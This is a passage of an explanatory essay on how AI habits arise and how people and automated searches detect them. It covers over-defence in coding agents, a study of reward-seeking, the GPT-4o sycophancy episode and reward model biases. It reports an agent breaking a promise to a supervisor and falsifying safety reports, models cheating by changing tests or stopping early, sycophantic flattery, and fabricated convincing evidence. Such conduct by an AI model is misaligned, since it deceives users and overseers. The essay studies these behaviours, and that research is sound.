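Twenty experienced developers rated 800 runs that had all completed their task. They gave runs with needless precautions an average of 2.58 out of 5, and the others 3.85. They would have accepted the result unchanged from 38% of the runs with needless precautions and 78% of those without. This counts against the idea that programmers like defensive work. However, the runs may have differed in other ways, and the rating form asked the developers to mark unnecessary actions, which may have made them stricter.

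It is weaker evidence about the raters whose votes train reward models. A developer who has to maintain the code will see the trouble a useless handler causes. Someone who compares two snippets for a minute may take the handler as a sign of expertise, as some voters may have done with jargon. A learned reward can also depend on appearance, as with the reward model that preferred a web page with broken buttons. Settling the question would require votes or scores on pairs of functions that differ only in their error handling.

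### Silent forks

A habit can also persist because the reward neither favours nor penalises it. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies over-defence, meaning defensive actions that a task doesn't require. Typical examples are rerunning a test that has already passed and checking code style when nobody asked.

Suppose a user asks an agent to run one test and report the result, and the test passes. The agent can report straight away or run the test again first. Neither choice changes a file, so a program that grades the final state of the project will give both the same score. The paper calls this a silent fork, a turn where the actions the agent could take next differ in whether the task needs them but all lead to the same outcome.

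An outcome reward provides no gradient there. In policy-gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning commonly used for language models, the contribution of a state s to the update is

Σₐ ∇π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after that action, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the probability fastest. At a silent fork, Q has the same value c for every action, so the sum becomes c · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this gradient is zero. Training on outcomes therefore neither encourages nor discourages the second test run.

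This result applies to only one turn, and the habit can still change for other reasons. The model uses the same parameters for every task, so training on a task where a second run catches a bug can make second runs more common where they are useless. The zero is also an average, so chance differences within a batch can still reinforce repetition, much as sampling can make one form of correct solution become dominant.

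To test whether over-defence leaves the outcome unchanged, the team wrote a rule-based checker that replays an agent's commands and marks those the task did not need. They applied it to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, during reinforcement learning. Over-defensive runs passed 97.8% of the time and the rest 96.5%. Even if over-defence caused the whole difference, the ratio of pass rates would multiply the odds of over-defence by only about 1.01.

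The team also looked at 317 turns where a successful run first became over-defensive. At 316 of them, neither the needless action nor the alternative changed the project's files. The team inferred that both would have passed, but did not run each alternative to the end. The inference is reasonable for a single turn, but a few test runs failed after the agent either repeated the full set of tests until it ran out of time or rewrote the test settings.

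### How much checking is too much?

Luo and colleagues gave 48 tasks from unfamiliar projects to four frontier models and to the small model, before and after training it with their ForkDPO method. Each task came in two versions. One included instructions on how much checking to do, such as running a named test once, and the other left the amount to the agent. The table gives the percentage of runs that the checker marked as over-defensive. For tasks without a stated amount, the last two columns split these runs into those that ran the project's full test suite and those excessive only in other ways.

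| Model | Amount stated | Amount not stated | Full test suite | Other excess only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 25.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4 | 82.6 | 51.1 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4 | 97.9 | 54.7 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.8 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after ForkDPO | 5.7 | 58.9 | 52.6 | 6.3 |

The frontier models' high rates, 64.0% to 97.9%, depend heavily on a debatable rule. In many of these tasks, the instruction without a stated amount was to "see whether the tests pass now". The checker counts a run of the full test suite as excessive, although many programmers would take the request to mean exactly that. Without the full-suite runs, the range is 14.3% to 43.2%. That still includes plenty of repeated tests and unrequested checks, and models still do much less of this when told how much is enough.

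### Training at the fork

The team tried to fix this by adding the checker to the reward in GRPO, which learns from differences between the scores in a group of runs. A run earned the reward only if it succeeded and contained no over-defensive action. After 12 rounds, the rate on tasks without a stated amount was 64.6%, compared with 59.4% at the start, a change well within the uncertainty.

A long run has many chances to go wrong. If a run passes five silent forks and the model acts sensibly at each with probability 0.5, only about 3% of runs are sensible throughout. In a group of six runs, there is about a 17% chance that some earn the reward and others don't. The remaining groups nearly always contain six identical scores, so the model learns nothing from them. In the experiment, 71% of the groups for tasks without a stated amount had identical scores.

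ForkDPO trains the model on pairs of actions from the same point in a run. The checker finds the first needless action in a successful run, and the model proposes up to 12 alternatives from that point. The first alternative that does exactly what the task still requires becomes the preferred action, and the needless action becomes the rejected one. Training also includes pairs that prefer a required check to finishing without it. In an earlier round without these extra pairs, the model often learned to skip required checks, and completion on one set of tasks fell from 99% to 70%.

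With both kinds of pair, the small model's rate fell from 70.3% to 58.9% (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 3.6 to 19.8 points), and its median run time fell from 143 seconds to 90. As a control, the team moved the over-defence pairs to random turns in the same runs. The rate then fell only to 67.7%, so the placement of the comparison made a difference, not just the extra training.

Almost all of the improvement was in repeated tests and extra checks. Full-suite runs barely changed, although 136 of the 317 over-defence pairs trained the model to avoid them. The paper's account of silent forks does not explain this difference.

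The experiment shows that a reward can leave over-defence unchanged and that a well-placed comparison can reduce it, but it does not show where the habit first came from. The small model may have copied programmers who run their tests twice, learned from tasks where checking helped, or picked it up from another model's outputs. Equal final pass rates are consistent with any of these histories.

It also doesn't explain the error handlers in `to_kilograms`. The checker mostly counted tests and checks that an agent ran, and few of the tasks involved defensive code. An extra test run usually leaves the project unchanged, but a handler changes the program and might affect a hidden test. The zero-gradient argument therefore applies to handlers only where the code gets the same score with and without them, as in the repairs that Zhu and colleagues studied. In those cases the reward neither favours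 nor penalises needless error handling, so a developer won't find a reward term to remove.

### When the habit serves an aim

Needless handlers could also come from reward-seeking, if the model writes them because it believes a grader rewards them. As with the storage tips, the output would usually look the same if the model were only trying to help the user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell these two aims apart by changing what a model believes. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A language model first writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, about a fictional state of affairs. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code that catches exceptions, while users prefer code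 that fails at once. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The team fine-tunes one copy of the model on each set and gives both copies the same coding tasks. The result is

gap = logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of answers with the feature and logit converts a share into log-odds. A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference more than the users'.

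The documents describe preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the model has no behaviour to copy. They also need to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials with only one party, models treated that party's preferences as everyone's, so a change in style could have been aimed at anyone. The prompt doesn't state the grader's preference, although that would have been simpler, because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

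The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained only capabilities, not safety. They used three neutral Python style choices: whether to catch exceptions or fail at once, which quotation marks to use, and whether to build lists in a single expression or a loop. Averaged over these features and 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

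That contrast is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, because that should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and the law. However, the increase was small or uncertain on some sets of tasks, and the average covers quotation marks and loops as well as error handling.

The effect was much larger in a test of honesty. An agent had to edit a file but could get permission only by promising a supervisor never to use the editing tool. It could then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish the task. One set of documents said the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences.

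| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards finished tasks | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | × 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | × 68 |

Before any of this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time. Most of its gap therefore comes from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The checkpoints differed similarly on a second task, in which the agent could falsify a safety report. The honesty tests are weaker evidence that the grader in particular had gained influence, because they lack the control with two parties other than the grader.

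Two other checks support the method. The team trained models to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party, although it did poorly with the model trained to please users. The method also gave larger gaps for two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained on tasks where they learned to cheat by changing the tests. When one of these models chose between single expressions and loops, its preference for the option the grader favoured averaged 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training.

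Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, and that fine-tuning may change more than the intended belief. The method also measures how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, which doesn't fully identify a model's aim. It would give the same result for a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for some further purpose.

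The experiment shows that outputs alone reveal little about whether a model is acting for reward. A late checkpoint that believes the grader rewards honesty keeps its promise 91% of the time, and it would look honest to someone who read only those transcripts. In another transcript, the model recalls that the grader rewards single quotation marks and uses them throughout a short, working function, but a programmer who simply preferred single quotation marks would have written the same code.

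Changing the prompt doesn't show which motive a model learned either. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested made smaller edits when the user asked them to preserve the code. They could have done so to help the user, or because they had learned to expect graders to reward following instructions.

The same aim can also produce opposite habits. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that reason about which tests an evaluation will probably run, write a few easy ones themselves, and stop as soon as these pass. Fu gives no counts, but if the description is right, an agent that expects a shallow test may stop checking too early, while one that expects a strict reviewer may check too much and fill `to_kilograms` with handlers. To find out whether such a belief causes the handlers, an investigator has to change the belief and see whether the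 handlers disappear.

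## How reliably people notice failure patterns

The diagnoses so far all began with someone noticing a pattern in a model's output. Users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, a researcher remembered seeing a few goblins in responses, and Karpathy was tired of exception handlers in model-written code. The value of such reports depends on how often people miss a real pattern and how often they report one that isn't there.

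"Spotting" a pattern involves four tasks, and someone can succeed at one and fail at another. The invented cooking assistant, whose recipes often end with a tip on storing leftovers, gives an example of each:

| Task | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an instance | This recipe ends with a storage tip | Skimming past it |
| Recognising a pattern | The assistant adds such tips unusually often | Missing a rare habit, or taking a coincidence for a habit |
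| Judging it undesirable | The tips are a fault | Liking each tip and never considering the total |
| Naming its cause | The reward favoured completeness | Blaming the wrong reward, or blaming a reward when there was none |

Naming the cause usually takes reward scores or training records. The other tasks need only outputs and people to read them.

### One reader and a rare habit

Suppose a habit appears in a share p of a model's answers, independently from one answer to the next. Someone who reads n answers sees it at least once with probability

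1 − (1 − p)^n

If a habit appears in 1 of 1,000 answers, a person who reads 200 answers has an 18% chance of seeing it. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 3,000 answers, which would take five months at 20 a day.

If an update raises the rate by 175%, as happened with "goblin" after GPT-5.1, the habit then appears in 2.75 of every 1,000 answers.

| Sightings in 200 answers | Chance before the update | Chance after the update |
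|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | 42% |
| At least two | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Most readers still see no failures after the update. Those who see one can't conclude much from it, because nearly a fifth of readers would have seen one before the update. A single person would have to read about 9,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

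Real readers do worse because they skim. If they overlook 40% of the instances, their chance of noticing at least one in 200 answers falls from 18% to 11%. Habits also cluster, as the goblins did under one personality, so many readers see even fewer instances.

### Many readers and many words

A large group of users can detect a change in a habit that a single reader can't. If a million people each read 200 answers, about 1,100 see the habit at least three times before the update, and about 18,000 do after it. The number of people with a good reason to complain rises 16-fold, although the habit becomes less than three times as common.

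But 1,100 people had that experience before anything changed, so a dozen forum posts are compatible with a perfectly stable rate.

A company with access to the logs can count how often a pattern appears. A million answers from each version would contain about 1,000 and 2,750 instances, and chance typically shifts the difference by only about 60. It is hard to know what to count, especially for a habit such as flattery, which has no fixed wording.

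Looking for many patterns at once produces false alarms. Suppose a model has 1,000 harmless quirks, each appearing in 1 of 1,000 answers. Someone who reads 200 answers with no particular quirk in mind has a 68% chance of seeing at least one quirk three or more times, and will probably think it means something. A fresh sample is a fairly good check, because any given quirk has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing three or more times in the next 200 answers.

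An analyst who compares the frequencies of 10,000 words in logs from before and after a release, testing each at the 5% level, will find about 500 apparent changes even if nothing has changed. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. A rise from 1,000 to 2,750 occurrences would easily pass this stricter test, but so would a rise to 1,300. A new release may really change the frequency of thousands of words, so someone still has to decide which changes are faults.

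### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had trouble with that decision in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the launch.

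Three kinds of evidence were available. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, votes and usage suggested that the small number of users who received the new model liked it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, so they may have noticed the pattern but described it differently. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company had to weigh favourable numbers against testers' vague concerns, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

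The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI concludes that it should have paid closer attention to the testers who felt the update was slightly off. That seems right for this launch, but it doesn't show that such feelings are generally reliable. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt the same way about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel this way about every update, their warning gave OpenAI no information about this one.

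The cause is also less certain than the fault. In its first account, the company attributes the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it adds that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no training run that left out one of the changes, so how much the vote-based signal contributed is unknown.

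### Why voters make poor inspectors

The favourable A/B test result is expected if users share the taste that training rewarded. For example, an answer with the storage tip beats one without it in 57% of comparisons when all else is equal. Suppose tuning has raised the tip's frequency from 1% to 17%, and users with the same taste compare one answer from the old model with one from the new. The new model wins 51.2% of the votes only because it offers the tip more often. If tuning had raised the frequency to 80%, the new model would win 55.9%, so more overuse of the tip would produce a better test result.

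The shared-taste problem is that people who voted for a feature have trouble seeing it as a fault, as does anyone with similar tastes. For example, raters who favour attractive faces even when asked to judge image quality are unlikely to report that a generator's faces are too attractive.

Voting on pairs of answers makes these patterns even harder to notice. A voter who compares two recipes sees at most one tip in each, so they don't experience the repetition. The same person could prefer the recipe with the tip every time and still dislike an assistant that always includes one. To detect that dislike, a developer would have to show people 50 answers from each model and ask which model they would rather keep using.

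A written standard can also help, because it lets testers object to something they enjoy, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the update came out. The expert testers knew the document well but still didn't name the problem.

A shared taste may not last, either. Users in the A/B test liked the new GPT-4o, but feedback after the launch helped persuade the company to withdraw it. Users may have changed their minds after longer exposure, or the complaints may have come from different people. Neither account includes the figures needed to tell which happened.

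### How well people recognise AI text

Little research directly tests how well people notice habits that tuning has produced. Far more studies test whether people can tell AI outputs from human ones, which requires some of the same abilities.

The best results for text come from people who use chatbots a lot. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers read non-fiction articles. Journalists had written half of them, and a language model had written the other half from the same headlines and subtitles. The readers labelled each article, rated their confidence and explained their decision. They received no training or feedback.

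| | Four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing | Five readers who often did |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles labelled as AI | about 52% | 3.3% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers did little better than chance but were almost as confident as the others. They suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. The experienced readers knew chatbots' formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings and overused words, such as "testament" and "crucial".

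The five experienced readers went on to judge four more sets of articles. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. Individual results varied more. One reader, who relied on signs of informality, recognised only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, and none of the ones rewritten to sound human. Another relied heavily on vocabulary and did worse on articles by Claude, whose typical words were unfamiliar. A majority vote of five can still be right when two readers are wrong, a safeguard that a company with one tester lacks.

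Five people are too few to show how well frequent users do in general, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because they resembled a reader who had already done very well. But all four also did well, which suggests that long use teaches people what a chatbot's writing is like.

### How well people recognise AI pictures

How well people spot AI-generated images depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged a selection of difficult images and were right 54% of the time, with little improvement when they tried again. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 85.2% for 1,664 adults, who each judged 20 portraits, half of them real photographs and half made by ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage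 points a year among people who used a phone.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measured how viewing time and picture selection affect people's ability to recognise AI pictures. In the main part of their experiment, 37,568 people judged 450 AI pictures and 149 photographs and were right about three-quarters of the time. They recognised 72% of the AI pictures when they had one second to look and 82% when they had 20 seconds. The team had picked the 450 pictures from more than 3,000 for their realism. It also generated new pictures from some of the same prompts and used all of them. The hand-picked pictures were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones.

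The study also compared the flaws people mentioned with the flaws in the pictures. Participants could say why they thought a picture was AI-generated, and the researchers examined the 218 AI pictures that people found hardest.

| Kind of flaw | Share of hard pictures that had it | Share of comments that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings | 58.7% | 21% |
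| Impossible anatomy | 51.4% | 61% |
| Style, such as waxy skin or cinematic light | 39.0% | 30% |

People seem to look at hands and faces and overlook faulty objects such as a guitar. Comparing their comments with the hardest pictures is a little unfair to them, because the comments also cover easy pictures, and a picture with an obviously wrong hand would not be among the hardest. But accuracy on the faulty objects also improved most with longer viewing, which fits the idea that people tend to miss them at first.

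People can also be right without knowing why. In the portrait experiment, 42.8% of participants said they had used the eyes, but they were slightly less accurate than others of the same age and sex. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a later analysis in which only one of nine listed visual cues, skin and surface texture, was associated with higher accuracy. A user's report that something looks wrong may therefore deserve more trust than their explanation of what is wrong.

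### What recognising AI origin leaves open

Any difference from human work can reveal that a model produced an output, but a learned proxy requires a difference between the model before and after preference tuning. The word "testament" may show that a chatbot wrote a text, whether the word came from raters' votes, fine-tuning examples or pretraining. None of these experiments showed people outputs from before and after tuning and asked what had changed.

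A person can recognise AI output without noticing a pattern in its failures, and the two abilities are not always needed together. The people who complained about GPT-4o already knew they were talking to a machine, and they needed to notice that it had started to flatter them. Someone else might recognise an AI portrait by a strange earring and never notice that the generator makes every face younger.

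The AI look does not reliably separate AI pictures from real photographs. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgments from some 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. Only three of more than 1,000 pictures fooled over 80% of the players, and all three were real photographs with striking light and colour. Only 12.6% of players recognised the hardest of these, a picture of American soldiers in Afghanistan, as real. AI pictures that looked like amateur snapshots often passed as genuine.

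Roca and colleagues suggest that people have learned to associate AI with a polished studio style, which developers encourage by tuning generators for aesthetics. If so, many people have recognised a habit that tuning rewarded, without knowing how tuning works. But the study didn't test where the style came from, and the example of the soldiers shows that the style alone is poor evidence of AI.

The task was also easier in the experiments than in ordinary use. Participants knew they were looking for AI-generated pictures, and many of the pictures were AI-generated. Suppose someone as accurate as the average participant in the portrait experiment checks 1,000 pictures for a defect that 10 of them have. They would flag about 8 of the 10 defective pictures and about 142 of the 990 sound ones.

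### Wrong answers that convince

Besides the visible features discussed above, a reward based on people's approval might also favour errors that people can't see. A well-known experiment seemed to show this happening.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned small language models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for the choice, and the other was to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after tuning without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

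| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before tuning | Wrong outputs approved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The tuned models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the others, so they had not become lazier. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by hand could be misled in the same way.

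Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary preference tuning has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut off the texts so early that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models didn't see the text at all. As a result, the reward could only favour arguments that sounded right, and the model could not learn to answer correctly.

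They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full text and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they left out part of the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounted for most of the improvement. But even with text missing, the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or other details.

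Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original finding that people approved more wrong outputs from those tuned models still stands, but the claim that a normal setup would produce such models has lost support. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

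The experiment remains a useful warning for anyone diagnosing a model tuned with a reward that can't measure correctness. A person who looked for odd words or needless lists in the tuned model's answers might find nothing wrong, because the fault was quoted evidence that didn't exist.

### People and models as judges of pictures

If people miss so many flaws, developers might use a model to look for them instead, but whether that helps depends on the flaw. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson) compared a human evaluator with several general models from 2024 and with small models trained for each task.

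| Task | Human | Best general model | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Are the objects placed as the prompt says? | 99% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Is the picture in the requested style? | 79% | 62.7% | 81.8% |

On anatomy, the general models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pictures showed a simple computer-generated body with either normal or impossible joint positions. The models often rejected bodies that were running or kicking a ball as impossible. When the team asked them to estimate the joint angles first, their estimates were reasonable, but their verdicts stayed near chance. The models apparently failed to work out which positions a body can take.

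A trained model did slightly better than the person on style. A trained model also matched a set of aesthetic scores more closely than the person did (a correlation of 0.85 versus 0.67), but another model produced those scores, so this is stronger evidence of imitation than of better aesthetic judgment.

Agreement on overall quality can hide differences in how well people and models notice specific flaws. Parthasarathy and colleagues also had more than 40 AI researchers rate pairs of pictures, and aesthetics was strongly linked to the overall rating for both people and models. A model judge may therefore approve the same glossy picture as the raters but be worse at noticing the extra arm in it.

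Newer models have overtaken people on at least one task, telling AI portraits from real photographs. Kim and colleagues gave the portraits from the human experiment to 19 models. The best of those available in June 2026 scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their twenties (88.5%). A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Judging joints is a different task, so these scores don't show whether current models have also caught up with people on anatomy.

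On average, people mistook real portraits for AI about as often as they mistook AI portraits for real, while many models made one of these errors far more often than the other. One model called 86.9% of all portraits AI, and another called nearly all of them real. The examples in the prompt also affected the models' answers. Over six runs with different examples, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, partly because of random variation between runs.

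The models' explanations were no more reliable than people's. When a model described an AI portrait as too smooth, it was 24 percentage points more likely than usual to classify the portrait correctly. When it described a real photograph that way, it was 78 points less likely to be correct. Models mostly called a face too smooth when their answer was "AI", whatever the picture showed. A developer who asks a model judge what is wrong with a picture may therefore get an explanation that reflects the model's answer rather than the picture. To learn whether skin texture affected the answer, the developer would have to edit the texture and ask again.

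## Automated searches for hidden preferences

Automated probing searches for features instead of relying on one person's hunch. A program proposes many features, tests each one and keeps those that matter, using only the model's inputs, outputs and scores. It can test far more features than a person could. It can also examine a reward model before anyone has trained a policy on it, when there is no habit to notice yet.

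Some of these methods look for features that raise a reward model's score, some translate the reward model into written grading rules, and others describe the votes it learned from. They can reveal a preference in the data or a feature that the reward model scores, but not which habits a policy will pick up from either, or whether the policy has an aim.

### Trying every word

The simplest search is exhaustive. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one built on Gemma 2.

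Reward models with similar training ranked words quite differently. One put "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own) near the top. Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" above "love". Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in unsafe, rejected answers in the training data, so the reward models learned to penalise the words instead of the harm.

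Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the team controlled for how positive each word is, the effect was significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. A word's frequency shouldn't affect its reward, but it strongly affects the probabilities a pretrained model learns, and reward models usually start from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) followed this up by training reward models from different pretrained models, controlling the source and amount of preference data, and found that the biases differed with the pretrained model. A developer who finds a strange preference in a reward model therefore can't assume it came from the raters.

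Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that it is unclear how results from scoring single words extend to the prompts people really use. The method can't score every longer answer either. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so a search over ordinary answers has to choose which ones to try.

### A search that proposes and tests features

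Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to make that choice. They look for features that a reward model likes and a capable judge dislikes, and measure both with counterfactual pairs. For a feature A, R(A) is the average gain in score from having it, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with it, counting a tie as half. Feature A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people because human judgments would cost too much. The search works as follows:

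1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as Python debugging or questions about made-up events, and language models turn each topic into many prompts. Six open models of different sizes answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores and proposes features that separate high scorers from low scorers. The program reverses the scores first, so the best-rewarded answers look like the worst ones, which steers the proposals towards faults. The instructions don't mention reward models, because the language model might then just list biases it has read about.
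3. Another language model adds each proposed feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and the program drops the features with the lowest R(A). The judge compares the versions for the remaining features, and the program drops those it likes best.
4. The program keeps the features with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A). A language model writes four variations of each, and the search returns to step 3.

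For each topic, the search tests 320 features over five rounds. It then tests the surviving features on new prompts, using editing models from three companies so that one editor's quirks can't produce a bias on their own. The researchers also correct for the number of features tested, then read the list themselves and remove duplicate features and any that people wouldn't mind.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of open reward models at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, the reward model's preference for 10 of the 17 and the judge's preference against them were both statistically significant. The candidates included ending Python help with "Hope this helps!" and adding a claim that the assistant learns continuously from its conversations.

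The preferences also depended on the topic. In a separate check of seven kinds of formatting, the reward model favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides. A search that averaged over all prompts could have missed the preference for lists.

### From a typo to triple spaces

The strangest candidate was a preference for three spaces between words, which came up in questions about politics. The search reached it through a chance typo in one of the sampled answers:

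| Round | Feature | Change in score | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model gave the first two features negative scores, so neither was a bias. Selection also depends on the judge's scores, and these features probably stayed in the search because the judge scored them so low. A search that kept only features with a positive score would have dropped typos immediately and never found spacing.

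Nobody reading chatbot answers would have found this preference, because none of the sampled answers used triple spaces. For the same reason, it may never become a visible habit. A gain of 0.41 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 60 in the ideal formula, so a layout that the starting model used in one answer in a million would appear in about one in 17,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not learn the biases they find, but argue that it is hard to predict which biases will come up during training.

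Invented facts are more serious because language models already produce them. On questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a brief quotation from a named official or agency. In one pair, the original answer said that it couldn't verify whether an update to the game *Elden Ring* had enabled play between different consoles and computers. The edited answer added that the game's developer had said "No crossplay changes."

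The researchers suspected that quotations were only one example of a broader pattern. They wrote a new feature by hand (specific but false details about the fictitious event) and tested it the same way. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of that size predicts that the version with the details would be preferred 93% of the time. The judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

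Wang and colleagues speculate that such rewards help explain why the preference-tuned models in Wen's experiment became more convincing without becoming more correct. That remains a guess, because they trained no policy on this reward model, and later work has weakened Wen's result.

### What the search is likely to miss

The researchers tested the proposal step with planted biases, preferences that someone adds on purpose to see whether a method finds them. They chose three features that a simple program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headings, and lists. Whenever an answer had the feature, they added a fixed amount to the reward model's score. They replaced the judge with a second copy of the reward model and subtracted the same amount from its score. They also added random noise to both scores.

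The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. How common the feature was mattered more than the noise, and proposals succeeded most often when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal in the sampled answers. The exact success rates are uncertain because each comes from only ten attempts, and the test covers only the first step of the search.

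Wang and colleagues conclude that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That seems fair, but the goblins weren't pervasive or, at first, obvious. A sample of a few hundred answers usually won't contain a word that rare. Later rounds can still reach a rare feature from a related one, as they did with triple spaces, but this depends on luck. Five rounds found more and stronger biases than a single large round with the same total number of proposals, though the team ran each version only once.

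The reward model may also have biases in the 13 topics for which the search produced no candidates, because the threshold was deliberately strict and the prompts were synthetic.

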